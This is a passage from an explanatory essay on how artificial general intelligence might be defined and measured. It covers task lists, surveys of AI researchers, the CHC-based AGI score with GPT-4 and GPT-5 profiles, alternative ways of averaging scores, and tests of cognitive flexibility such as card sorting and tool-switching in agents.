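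One argument against requiring a body is that a person who becomes paralysed doesn't lose their general intelligence. Part of what the coffee test adds to a test of reasoning is a test of the machine's arms and cameras. Morris and colleagues allow that a machine might need experience of the physical world to become good at some cognitive tasks. If so, a body would be part of one route to AGI without being part of its definition.

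The boundary between physical and cognitive work also depends on equipment. A surgeon who operates with a scalpel is doing physical work, but if the surgeon controls a robot from a console, the same operation starts to look like using a computer, which counts as cognitive. As more machinery can be controlled by software, a definition limited to cognitive tasks will cover more work in the physical world, even if its wording stays the same.

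The third difficulty is that the set of paid tasks changes. Nilsson knew that many jobs would disappear, as buggy-whip making had, so he proposed testing whether machines *could* do the jobs, whether or not anyone used them that way. This deals with jobs that people keep for themselves by choice or by law, but it doesn't settle which year's jobs belong on the list.

New technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over the old tasks one by one, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in a chapter for the OECD. Electric street lighting, for instance, made the lamplighter's round unnecessary rather than automating it. If the list of tasks always contains the work that people are currently paid for, machines may never be able to do everything on it, because each job they take over drops off the list and leaves the jobs they can't do.

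Fixing the date prevents this. The 2019 survey compared machines with the median person paid to do each task in 2019. But an old list can become too easy. In 1800 most working people were farmers, and machines now do most of what those farmers did. A fully driverless farm could outperform the people of 1800 at most of their work without being able to hold a conversation. So a dated list of paid work measures generality only if the work of that year was varied and the machine has to do nearly all kinds of it.

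Some people measure economic results instead of listing tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. They like that the task is complex and realistic, but they consider the test narrower than the charter and worry that a system seeking only profit might pursue it in harmful ways. METR mentions another proposal, that AGI means the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. Growth also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology, so a machine could be capable of nearly all human work for years before it met this definition.

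### How wording changes forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers show how much these choices can affect expectations. The organisation AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will reach "high-level machine intelligence", which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when the same is true of every occupation.

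An occupation is made up of tasks, and coordinating those tasks is itself a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems to follow that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. So full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

The researchers forecast a much later date for full automation than for every task. In the 2016 survey, which 352 of them answered, the average forecast gave full automation a 50 percent chance of being possible within 122 years. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, the equivalent date was 2116 for full automation and about 70 years earlier, in the late 2040s, for every task. The full-automation date had been 2164 in the 2022 survey, so the change of wording made a bigger difference than the 48-year shift between two surveys a year apart.

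Real-world obstacles to automation don't explain the gap well, because the 2023 question was about when automation would be feasible and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents may have pictured a task as something short and separate, and an occupation as a whole job in which small errors add up. They also had to estimate dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they considered all occupations, and any of these could have made full automation seem harder. The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

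The dates are weak evidence of what researchers expect now, because the respondents gave them before the models of 2026 existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario between 20 April and 11 May 2026. A date for that scenario can't be compared directly with either of AI Impacts' dates, and it can't show whether researchers would still put "every task" and "every occupation" 70 years apart.

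## Averaging abilities or requiring every one

Tasks are hard to count because there is no natural size for one task. A definition can instead count the abilities that people use across many tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and depth of that adult's skills. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. The points add up to an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent is AGI.

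"A Definition of AGI" compares an AI system with one very capable person, not with the combined expertise of all well-educated people. It leaves out motor skills, touch and the specialist know-how that employers pay for, and it uses separate names for AI that could replace workers and AI that could design a pandemic.

### Where the ten abilities come from

The abilities come from research on human intelligence tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the link is stronger between some tests than between others. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably do well in a general-knowledge quiz, but vocabulary is a weaker guide to how well they can rotate shapes in their head.

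Factor analysis is a statistical method for summarising these patterns. A researcher gives many tests to many people, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for the correlations. For example, the vocabulary test and the quiz might share a factor that the researcher names "acquired knowledge".

The factors also correlate with each other, so the researcher can analyse them in the same way. This produces a single general factor, *g*, which represents the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental task to be good at the rest. It describes differences among people rather than a part of the brain, so nobody could discover it by testing one person.

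The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) arranges these findings in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. The theory combines the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who distinguished reasoning about new problems from acquired knowledge, with John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Kevin McGrew's 2009 version lists 16 broad abilities, and the theory has more than 80 narrow ones. McGrew also co-wrote the AGI definition, which omits the abilities involving smell, touch and bodily movement.

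Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC because it has more empirical support than any other model of human intelligence, and because almost all the major individual intelligence tests now follow it to some extent. But this support comes from studies of people, and abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports on models' scores on four AI tests. In 2023 and 2024, a single dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation among the models. After models that reason at length before answering arrived, it accounted for 64 percent.

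A person with a high average rarely has an ability near zero, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. If a machine's abilities vary more independently, a high average is weaker evidence about any one of them.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
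|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a document, correcting typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds or images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
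| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

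Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles "jagged", meaning that abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. The table can't show how far above human level a system is, because it gets ten points for matching a well-educated adult at mathematics and no more for surpassing one.

Several of the middling scores also combine strong and weak results. GPT-5's six points for auditory processing came from full marks for transcribing speech and two of the three points for its voice. It got nothing for judging music, keeping a beat or handling the separate sounds in words. Its four points for retrieval all came from fluency, and it earned none of the four available for avoiding invented facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts.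 Anthropic's Claude models did this far less often, which Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott take as a sign that ordinary engineering can fix the problem.

These scores date from 2025, so GPT-5's 57 percent is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would score. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

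Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

A score of 100 percent is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents mastery of everything they test, which is more than having a college degree. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem, and the same person must also repeat a rhythm accurately. Few graduates could do all of this, so most people would fall short of "human level" under this definition, as they would under several others.

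### What an average can hide

A system with full marks for nine abilities and nothing for the tenth would score 90 percent. Adding up the points is a form of compensatory scoring, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scored 90 percent but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also recommends profiles, based on comparing the system with people who did the same tasks.

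Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the way the scores are combined. He argues that an AI that fails completely at long-term memory or perception isn't general, whatever its average. His alternative uses a family of averages called generalized means. If a system has *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, its generalized mean is:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

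To calculate the generalized mean, you raise each score to the power *p*, average the results, and then take the *p*th root. Lowering *p* reduces how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses, which brings the result closer to the system's worst score.

Suppose a machine has only two abilities and scores 80 for one and 20 for the other.

- When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average: (80 + 20) / 2 = 50.
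- As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. You multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root, which here gives √(80 × 20) = 40.
- When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the reciprocals: 2 / (1/80 + 1/20) = 32.
- As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, 20.

A machine that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 under all four rules, so the differences come entirely from the imbalance between the two scores. Fourati's combined measure averages the generalized means over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The table shows each rule's result for the two-ability machine and the OpenAI models.

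| Rule | Machine with 80 and 20 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean, as reported | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 40 | 7 | 24 |

The 58 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its true geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces any zero with one millionth, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of ability.

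The size of that constant largely determines the geometric mean. If full marks are 1, GPT-5 would get about 39 percent with a floor of one hundredth and about 4 percent with a floor of one trillionth. GPT-4's mean rounds to zero even with Fourati's floor because it scored zero on four abilities. His combined measure is less sensitive to the floor. Without one, GPT-5's score would fall only from 24 to about 22.

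The floor also shows a general problem with strict rules. They are very sensitive to small differences near zero, and few tests are precise enough to justify that sensitivity. If a grader gave GPT-5 a score of 1 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 39, while its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point.

Strict rules also depend on how the list divides up abilities. McGrew's 2009 list had a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval. If the AGI definition had kept storage and retrieval together and averaged their scores, GPT-5 would have scored 20 out of 100 for memory. Without any change in the model, its minimum would have risen from zero to 20 and its geometric mean from zero to about 54. Its ordinary average would have risen only from 57 to 61.

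Finer divisions have the opposite effect. Fourati also calculated geometric means *within* each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70 to 19, mainly because of a zero on a one-point card-sorting item, and its auditory score fell from 60 to almost nothing. He concludes that the original scores were probably inflated. But by the same calculation, a person with perfect hearing who couldn't keep a beat would also get a very low auditory score.

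Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Fourati cites these results as further support for the combined measure, because they are closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence, since an easier set of puzzles would have produced higher percentages, perhaps close to 58, without any change in how balanced GPT-5's abilities were.

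The ordinary average has arbitrary features too. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but bases half of its generality score on a category that combines vision, smell, touch and movement, so a system that had none of these but was perfect at everything else would score 50 percent.

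Even so, an average is useful for tracking progress. GPT-5 could process images and speech and do calculus, none of which GPT-4 could do in these tests, yet both models have a minimum score of zero. Fourati agrees that the minimum is usually impractical, because it changes only when the worst ability improves.

Averaging abilities and requiring every one give the same result when the pass mark is 100 percent. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most ten points, so a system needs full marks in all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore interprets the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, which a jagged system doesn't have. With a lower pass mark, the two approaches can give different results. A system could reach the 95 percent in Khoja's forecast with full marks for nine abilities and half marks for memory storage.

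### People who lack an ability

Requiring every ability gives results that are hard to accept when the rule is applied to people. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison could still follow a conversation and remember much of his early life, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events for the rest of his life. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he had an IQ of 112, above the average of 100.

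Molaison would have scored close to zero for long-term memory storage. If his lowest score were the right measure of general intelligence, he would have had almost none. His average score could be as high as 90 percent, depending on his other abilities, which fits better with his IQ.

The strict rule also works badly for blind and deaf people. A blind person would lose nearly all the points for visual processing and most of those for visual working memory, and a deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing. Their lowest scores would be at or near zero, even though blindness and deafness don't prevent someone from being generally intelligent. The lost points would lower their scores under the ordinary average too.

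Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The same reasoning seems to apply to eyes and ears. They could reply that their visual tests also cover spatial reasoning, such as working out which flat pattern folds into a cube. But a blind person can do a similar puzzle with pieces of cardboard, so a fair test of spatial reasoning would let people use whichever senses they have.

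A more plausible version of the strict rule would require only the abilities that many others depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". But a car needs only some of its parts to run, such as the fuel pump, and can do without others, such as the radio.

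By this standard, Molaison's amnesia was a much more serious limitation than blindness. Blind people practise law, write software and run businesses, using touch and hearing to get much of the information that others get by sight. Molaison couldn't live independently. He could not have trained for a new profession or kept track of a project from one week to the next, even though his vocabulary and reasoning were good enough for many kinds of work.

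His case also shows why a set of short tests can miss the effects of a gap in one ability. An intelligence test takes an hour or two, so someone who forgets it by the next day can still do well. Most of the sample questions for the other nine abilities are also short, and GPT-5 could get full marks for mathematics and writing with no long-term memory storage. The effects would be clearer in work that lasts weeks or months, like the long projects in METR's definition of AGI.

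Some weaknesses lower the scores for other abilities. Khoja and Hiscott discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The top models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as written descriptions instead of pictures, and with the descriptions they beat most people. This suggests that they could do the reasoning, but that poor vision lowered their scores. This kind of weakness already lowers an average more than once, through the vision score and again through the reasoning score.

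To look for abilities that others depend on, somebody has to decide which activities count. Poor musical judgment, for example, hardly hinders an accountant but greatly hinders an orchestra conductor. Choosing the activities brings back the list of tasks that the list of abilities was meant to replace.

### Whether tools fill a gap or disguise it

How much a missing ability limits a person or an AI system also depends on the available tools. A screen reader lets a blind programmer work with text on a computer, and a forgetful person can keep a diary. AI systems have similar aids. A long context window, which is the material a model can process at once, can hold an entire codebase or the record of many earlier conversations. Search tools can look up facts that the model can't reliably produce on its own.

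Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Using a long context in place of long-term memory is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. Search helps with facts, but they argue that it can't replace a memory that changes with experience. The blog post *Continual Learning* gives the examples of work on a large codebase, where information disappears once the context is full, and a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

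A diary has the same limits for a person with amnesia. After a week, he could read all of it at breakfast. After ten years, reading it would take most of the day, and he would still lack the skill that comes from ten years of practice. An index would help if he knew what to look for.

But not every aid disguises a weakness. We don't conclude that people who use notebooks and calendars can't remember appointments, and a definition based on results should treat machines the same way. There is also evidence that better software can close a large gap in performance. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act during a test or a job. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The same model scored 99.9 percent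 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

That result supports the view that memory outside the model's weights can be a real ability of the whole system. It doesn't show that the same approach would work for a year-long job, where there is far more to store and most of it is irrelevant on any given day. The result also means that a score applies to a particular combination of model and harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes another setup, in which Astra could run its own code. An employer would want to know what the whole combination can do, while a researcher looking for a model's weaknesses also needs to test it with fewer aids.

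One way to tell whether an aid has filled a gap is to test the missing ability for as long as people need it to last. Hendrycks and colleagues include an item on whether a system remembers a user's preferences and applies them without a reminder. A user could explain how she wants her company's balance sheets formatted, give the system a month of unrelated work, and then ask for a balance sheet. If the system consults its own notes and gets the format right, it has the ability she needs. If she first has to find the old conversation and paste it in, the aid hasn't filled the gap, because she is still doing the remembering.

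## Moving fluidly between tasks

A list of tasks or abilities describes each one separately, but ordinary work mixes them. Within ten minutes, a hotel receptionist might check in a guest, explain the train timetable and deal with a flood on the third floor. On one view, moving easily between tasks like this makes intelligence general, however well someone does each one.

### Who thinks flexibility is what matters

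In *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence*, Marcus repeats a definition that he proposed in 2022 after consulting Goertzel and Legg. It requires AGI to be "flexible and general", and about as resourceful and reliable as people, or more so. Marcus argues that language models don't meet it because they aren't reliable enough, so he doesn't think flexibility alone is sufficient.

In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus describes generality as "the ability to cope with new things", which is more than moving between familiar ones. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he complains that people who believe AGI is already here confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which he considers historically central to the idea of AGI.

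Other people imply that flexibility is what matters without arguing for it. Agüera y Arcas comes close when he counts the first language models as AGI, but his claim is about the range of requests they could take, not how easily they moved between them. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, note that people often describe AGI as adapting across many tasks with human-like flexibility, and they adopt this description without defending it.

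Someone who defines generality as the ability to move between tasks might point out that making a chess program stronger doesn't make it more general. Neither does combining it with other excellent programs, because somebody still has to pick the right one for each job. A general intelligence can go from one job to the next by itself, so they might conclude that generality consists in that ability. That inference is weak, because a general intelligence may also need several other things.

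### Four meanings of "moving fluidly"

The phrase can describe at least four abilities, all of which a good receptionist has:

- Switching between known tasks. She finishes checking in a guest and takes a dinner booking, which follows different rules. Psychologists call this task-switching.
- Doing several tasks at once. She prints an invoice while listening to a caller.
- Carrying knowledge from one task to another. She once learned to calm diners whose table the restaurant had double-booked, and she now does the same with guests whose room is taken.
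- Noticing that the task has changed. A guest who is asking about checkout times mentions a pain in his chest. Nobody announces that her task is now to get medical help.

A machine can have one of these abilities without the others: doing several tasks at once, carrying knowledge across tasks, switching between known tasks, and noticing an unannounced change. The owner of a program can often get it to do several tasks at once by running copies on more computers, which reveals little about how general the program is. Carrying knowledge across tasks is a kind of learning, and it bears on skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and experience. Psychologists have standard tests for switching between known tasks and for noticing an unannounced change.

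### Measuring the cost of a switch

In 1995 the psychologists Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people pairs of characters such as "G7". One task was to classify the letter as a vowel or a consonant, and the other was to classify the digit as odd or even. The task changed on every second trial, so the order was letter, letter, digit, digit, and people always knew which task came next.

This design gives equal numbers of trials on which the task has just changed and trials on which it repeats. The switch cost is the time or accuracy that people lose on a trial after a change of task, compared with a repeated task. Suppose one person takes 860, 900, 840 and 880 milliseconds on four trials after a change, and 640, 660, 630 and 670 milliseconds on four repeats. (These times are invented.) The averages are 870 and 650, so:

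switch cost = 870 − 650 = 220 milliseconds

The calculation for accuracy is similar. Someone who gets 96 percent of the repeats right and 91 percent of the trials after a change has a switch cost of five percentage points.

Subtracting one average from the other removes the effect of the person's general speed, so a low switch cost is not evidence of skill. Someone who took 1,500 milliseconds on every trial would be slower than the person in the example but would have no switch cost.

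Rogers and Monsell found that giving people more time to prepare reduced the slowdown from switching tasks but didn't eliminate it. So people aren't perfectly fluid even when switching between two trivial tasks they know well. A pocket calculator, by contrast, switches from addition to division without slowing down.

### Conversations that change the subject

Unlike a calculator, a language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, so an earlier task can interfere with a later one. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, tested this with four models that are now several generations old. They gave each model a conversation of six exchanges about one kind of task, with correct answers, and then asked a question of a different kind. They compared each model's accuracy on these questions with and without the earlier conversation.

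The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. A fall from 50 to 45 percent correct would count as −10.

| Earlier part of the conversation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More algebra (no switch) | +16 | 0 | −1 | +33 |
| Summarising news | −10 | −8 | −19 | −23 |
| Answering questions about tweets | −14 | −8 | −12 | −8 |
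| Judging whether film reviews are positive | +2 | −9 | −13 | +12 |

Most of the switches made the models worse at algebra, but two made them better. Some of the estimates are also very uncertain. For example, GPT-3.5's drop after summarising news was smaller than the margin Gupta and colleagues report for it. When the final question was about a film review, the changes were much smaller, and the largest fall was about 5 percent. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the size of the drop and how different the two tasks were.

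*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) compares an earlier conversation about a different task with an equally long one about the same task. Using no earlier conversation as the baseline would mix the effect of switching tasks with the effect of a longer input. The paper's design is also closer to Rogers and Monsell's comparison of switches with repeats.

But it creates a new problem, because earlier questions and answers about the same task also serve as worked examples. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of questions right with no conversation, 75 percent after a conversation about the same task and 60 percent after one about a different task. Gupta and colleagues' method would show no loss from the switch, while Kawarada and colleagues' method would show a 20 percent loss, because (60 − 75) / 75 = −0.2. That loss comes from the missing worked examples, since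 the model does as well after the unrelated conversation as it does with no conversation.

Kawarada and colleagues tested four models on six tasks, some with images and some with text only. After five exchanges about text, the models' performance fell by 19 to 43 percent when they switched to a task with images, compared with only 1 to 8 percent when they switched from images to text. Some of this difference may come from the examples rather than the switch, since a model that has seen five image captions can imitate the style of caption that scores well.

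Switching between a task that needs reasoning and one that doesn't did not significantly worsen performance. The models had much more trouble switching from text to pictures, though a person might consider the need for reasoning the most important difference between two tasks.

### The card-sorting test

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the new question makes it obvious that the task has changed. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, examines whether people notice a change that nobody mentions. Psychologists use it to measure cognitive flexibility, the ability to shift between rules or ways of thinking. In a typical version, it works like this:

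1. Four key cards lie on the table, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles.
2. The tester hands over another card, say two red circles, and asks which key card it belongs with. It matches the triangle in colour, the stars in number and the blue circles in shape.
3. The person chooses a key card, and the tester says only "right" or "wrong".
4. The person uses this feedback to work out the rule. If putting the card with the red triangle is right, the rule is colour.
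5. After ten right answers in a row, the tester silently changes the rule, perhaps to shape. Sorting by colour now gets the answer "wrong".
6. The test continues with new cards and further changes of rule. A short version ends after 64 cards.

A choice that still follows the old rule is a perseverative error. Even a perfect player will usually make one after each change, because the tester's "wrong" is the only sign that the rule has changed. A flexible person soon tries another rule instead of continuing to sort by colour, as a rigid person would. Someone can also find the new rule and then lose it, which psychologists count separately as a failure to maintain set.

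Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave the 64-card version to three models and 30 healthy young adults. They showed the models either pictures of the cards or written descriptions, and told them either to answer immediately or to reason step by step. Each model took the test ten times under each combination of conditions. The table shows how many runs of ten right answers each model completed on average. The people averaged 4.7.

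| Model | Immediate answer, pictures | Immediate answer, text | Reasoning, pictures | Reasoning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The same model could look very rigid or as flexible as a person, depending on whether it had room to reason. To check that the models weren't just remembering a famous test, Hao and colleagues rewrote it as a puzzle about alien planets, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The pattern of results was similar, so the models probably didn't depend on the familiar wording, but they may still have recognised the puzzle's structure, which hadn't changed.

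Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. In their version, the rule changes after five right answers in a row. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of attempts needed to get those five, so one mistake followed by five right answers scores 5/6, or about 0.83. People averaged 0.78 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.84 when they could see them, as the models always could.

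Haznitrama and colleagues also tested the models on abstract reasoning and spatial working memory. The models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range. With pictures, the weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

The models' card-sorting scores were only weakly correlated with their scores on Gupta and colleagues' test of changing tasks in conversation (r = 0.24). With only ten models, the true correlation could be much stronger or zero. But a weak link would make sense, because card sorting requires a model to discover a hidden change, while the conversation test requires it to ignore what came before an obvious change.

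### Agents whose tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card-sorting idea to a task closer to everyday work. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, had to find times for meetings. They had three groups of tools that appeared to do the same job, but only one group worked at a time. At certain points in a 90-turn session, Ye changed which group worked without telling the agents.

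Ye's switching score is calculated by taking the share of an agent's calls that go to the working group after each change, then multiplying these shares. An agent that makes half its calls to the right group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score can make a successful agent look bad, because an agent that always calls two groups gets a usable answer every time. The table therefore also shows how often each agent completed the task after a change to a group that had never worked before.

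| Model | Tasks completed | Switching score | Switching score with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest switching scores but completed the most tasks. It usually kept calling the working group along with others. DeepSeek tended to pick one group early and keep calling it, which worked well only if that group was the right one.

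The added instruction was for the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. It greatly improved the scores of the two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, but barely affected the other two. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore adapt but didn't do so efficiently by default. However, the instruction gave them the right strategy, which is part of what people must work out for themselves in a card-sorting test.

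These experiments all predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how flexible the best models of late 2026 are. They do show that a single figure for flexibility can mislead, because the result can depend on the prompt, the form of the input and whether the score rewards efficiency or success.

### How much flexibility counts in two frameworks

Marcus puts flexibility first, but it counts for little in the most detailed attempts to measure AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues include card sorting, under the name "adaptation", as part of on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities. It is worth 1 percent of the total score, so a system that never noticed a change of rule could still score 99 percent if the weakness didn't affect its other results.

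GPT-5 got none of that 1 percent, which is surprising because older models had matched people on a text version of the test. It failed possibly because Hendrycks and colleagues ran it in "Auto" mode, in which the software sets how long the model reasons. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the models that answered immediately also failed. A difference in the test's format or pass mark could also explain the result.

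*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Cognitive flexibility is one of six executive functions, which also include planning and the ability to suppress a habit. The framework defines it as the "ability to switch between different tasks, concepts, or ways of thinking".

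The framework puts other parts of "moving fluidly" under separate headings, with noticing a sudden change in the surroundings under attention, noticing one's own errors under metacognition, and gaining a skill through practice under learning. The receptionist whose guest has chest pains would need several of these at once. Separating them makes it easier to find out why a system failed to adapt, but no single entry corresponds to the fluid movement people mean when they call an intelligence flexible.

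The framework compares AI systems with adults who have at least finished secondary school, and it treats a score below their median in any faculty as a significant weakness. But it doesn't specify how to combine the results within a faculty, so excellent planning could still hide poor flexibility. The tests are also unfinished. Google DeepMind launched a hackathon to build some of them when it announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

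### A dispatcher with a thousand programs

A piece of software called a dispatcher could read each request and send it to one of a thousand narrow programs, each expert at a single job, such as translating French or summarising English contracts. The dispatcher would take the same time to respond whatever the previous request was, so its switch cost would be zero.

Suppose a dispatcher sends each request to one of a thousand specialised programs. If a user requests an English summary of a French contract and none of the programs does that, the dispatcher returns an error. A person who could translate French and summarise contracts would do one and then the other. The dispatcher's owner could add a program for this request, but there are 999,000 ways to run two different programs in sequence, and that count excludes wholly new tasks.

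So switching easily between known tasks isn't sufficient for general intelligence. But if the dispatcher could combine its programs to handle almost any request, being made of separate parts would be a poor reason to call it narrow. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules, and points out that the human brain has specialised modules too.

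The dispatcher lacks Marcus's "ability to cope with new things", and no test of switching between its thousand programs would reveal that. Failing at a task doesn't by itself set the dispatcher apart, since everyone fails at something. A receptionist who speaks no Hungarian will also fail to translate a Hungarian letter. But she can recognise a few names, find a dictionary or ask a colleague, and she'll be better prepared for the next letter, while the dispatcher will return the same error tomorrow.

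### A beginner at everything

A second system switches between tasks instantly but does them all at a beginner's level. It plays legal but weak chess, writes stiff letters and makes frequent mistakes when keeping accounts. If generality is independent of skill, this system is highly general. Morris and colleagues could place it in the general column of their matrix at the Emerging level, which requires only the performance of an unskilled person.

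A ten-year-old is a beginner at most things and still has general intelligence, which suggests that an AI system could too. But a ten-year-old improves, and we may be giving her credit for that. The comparison would be much less convincing if the system were still a beginner at chess after a year of practice.

"Whatever the level" can't be literally true, because a system has to be doing a task before it can switch away from it. A program that answers every question at random can move from history to physics without losing accuracy, but only because its answers were never better than chance. Hao and colleagues found a real example. The models that answered immediately from pictures made fairly few perseverative errors, which would normally suggest flexibility, but this was because they mostly weren't following any rule.

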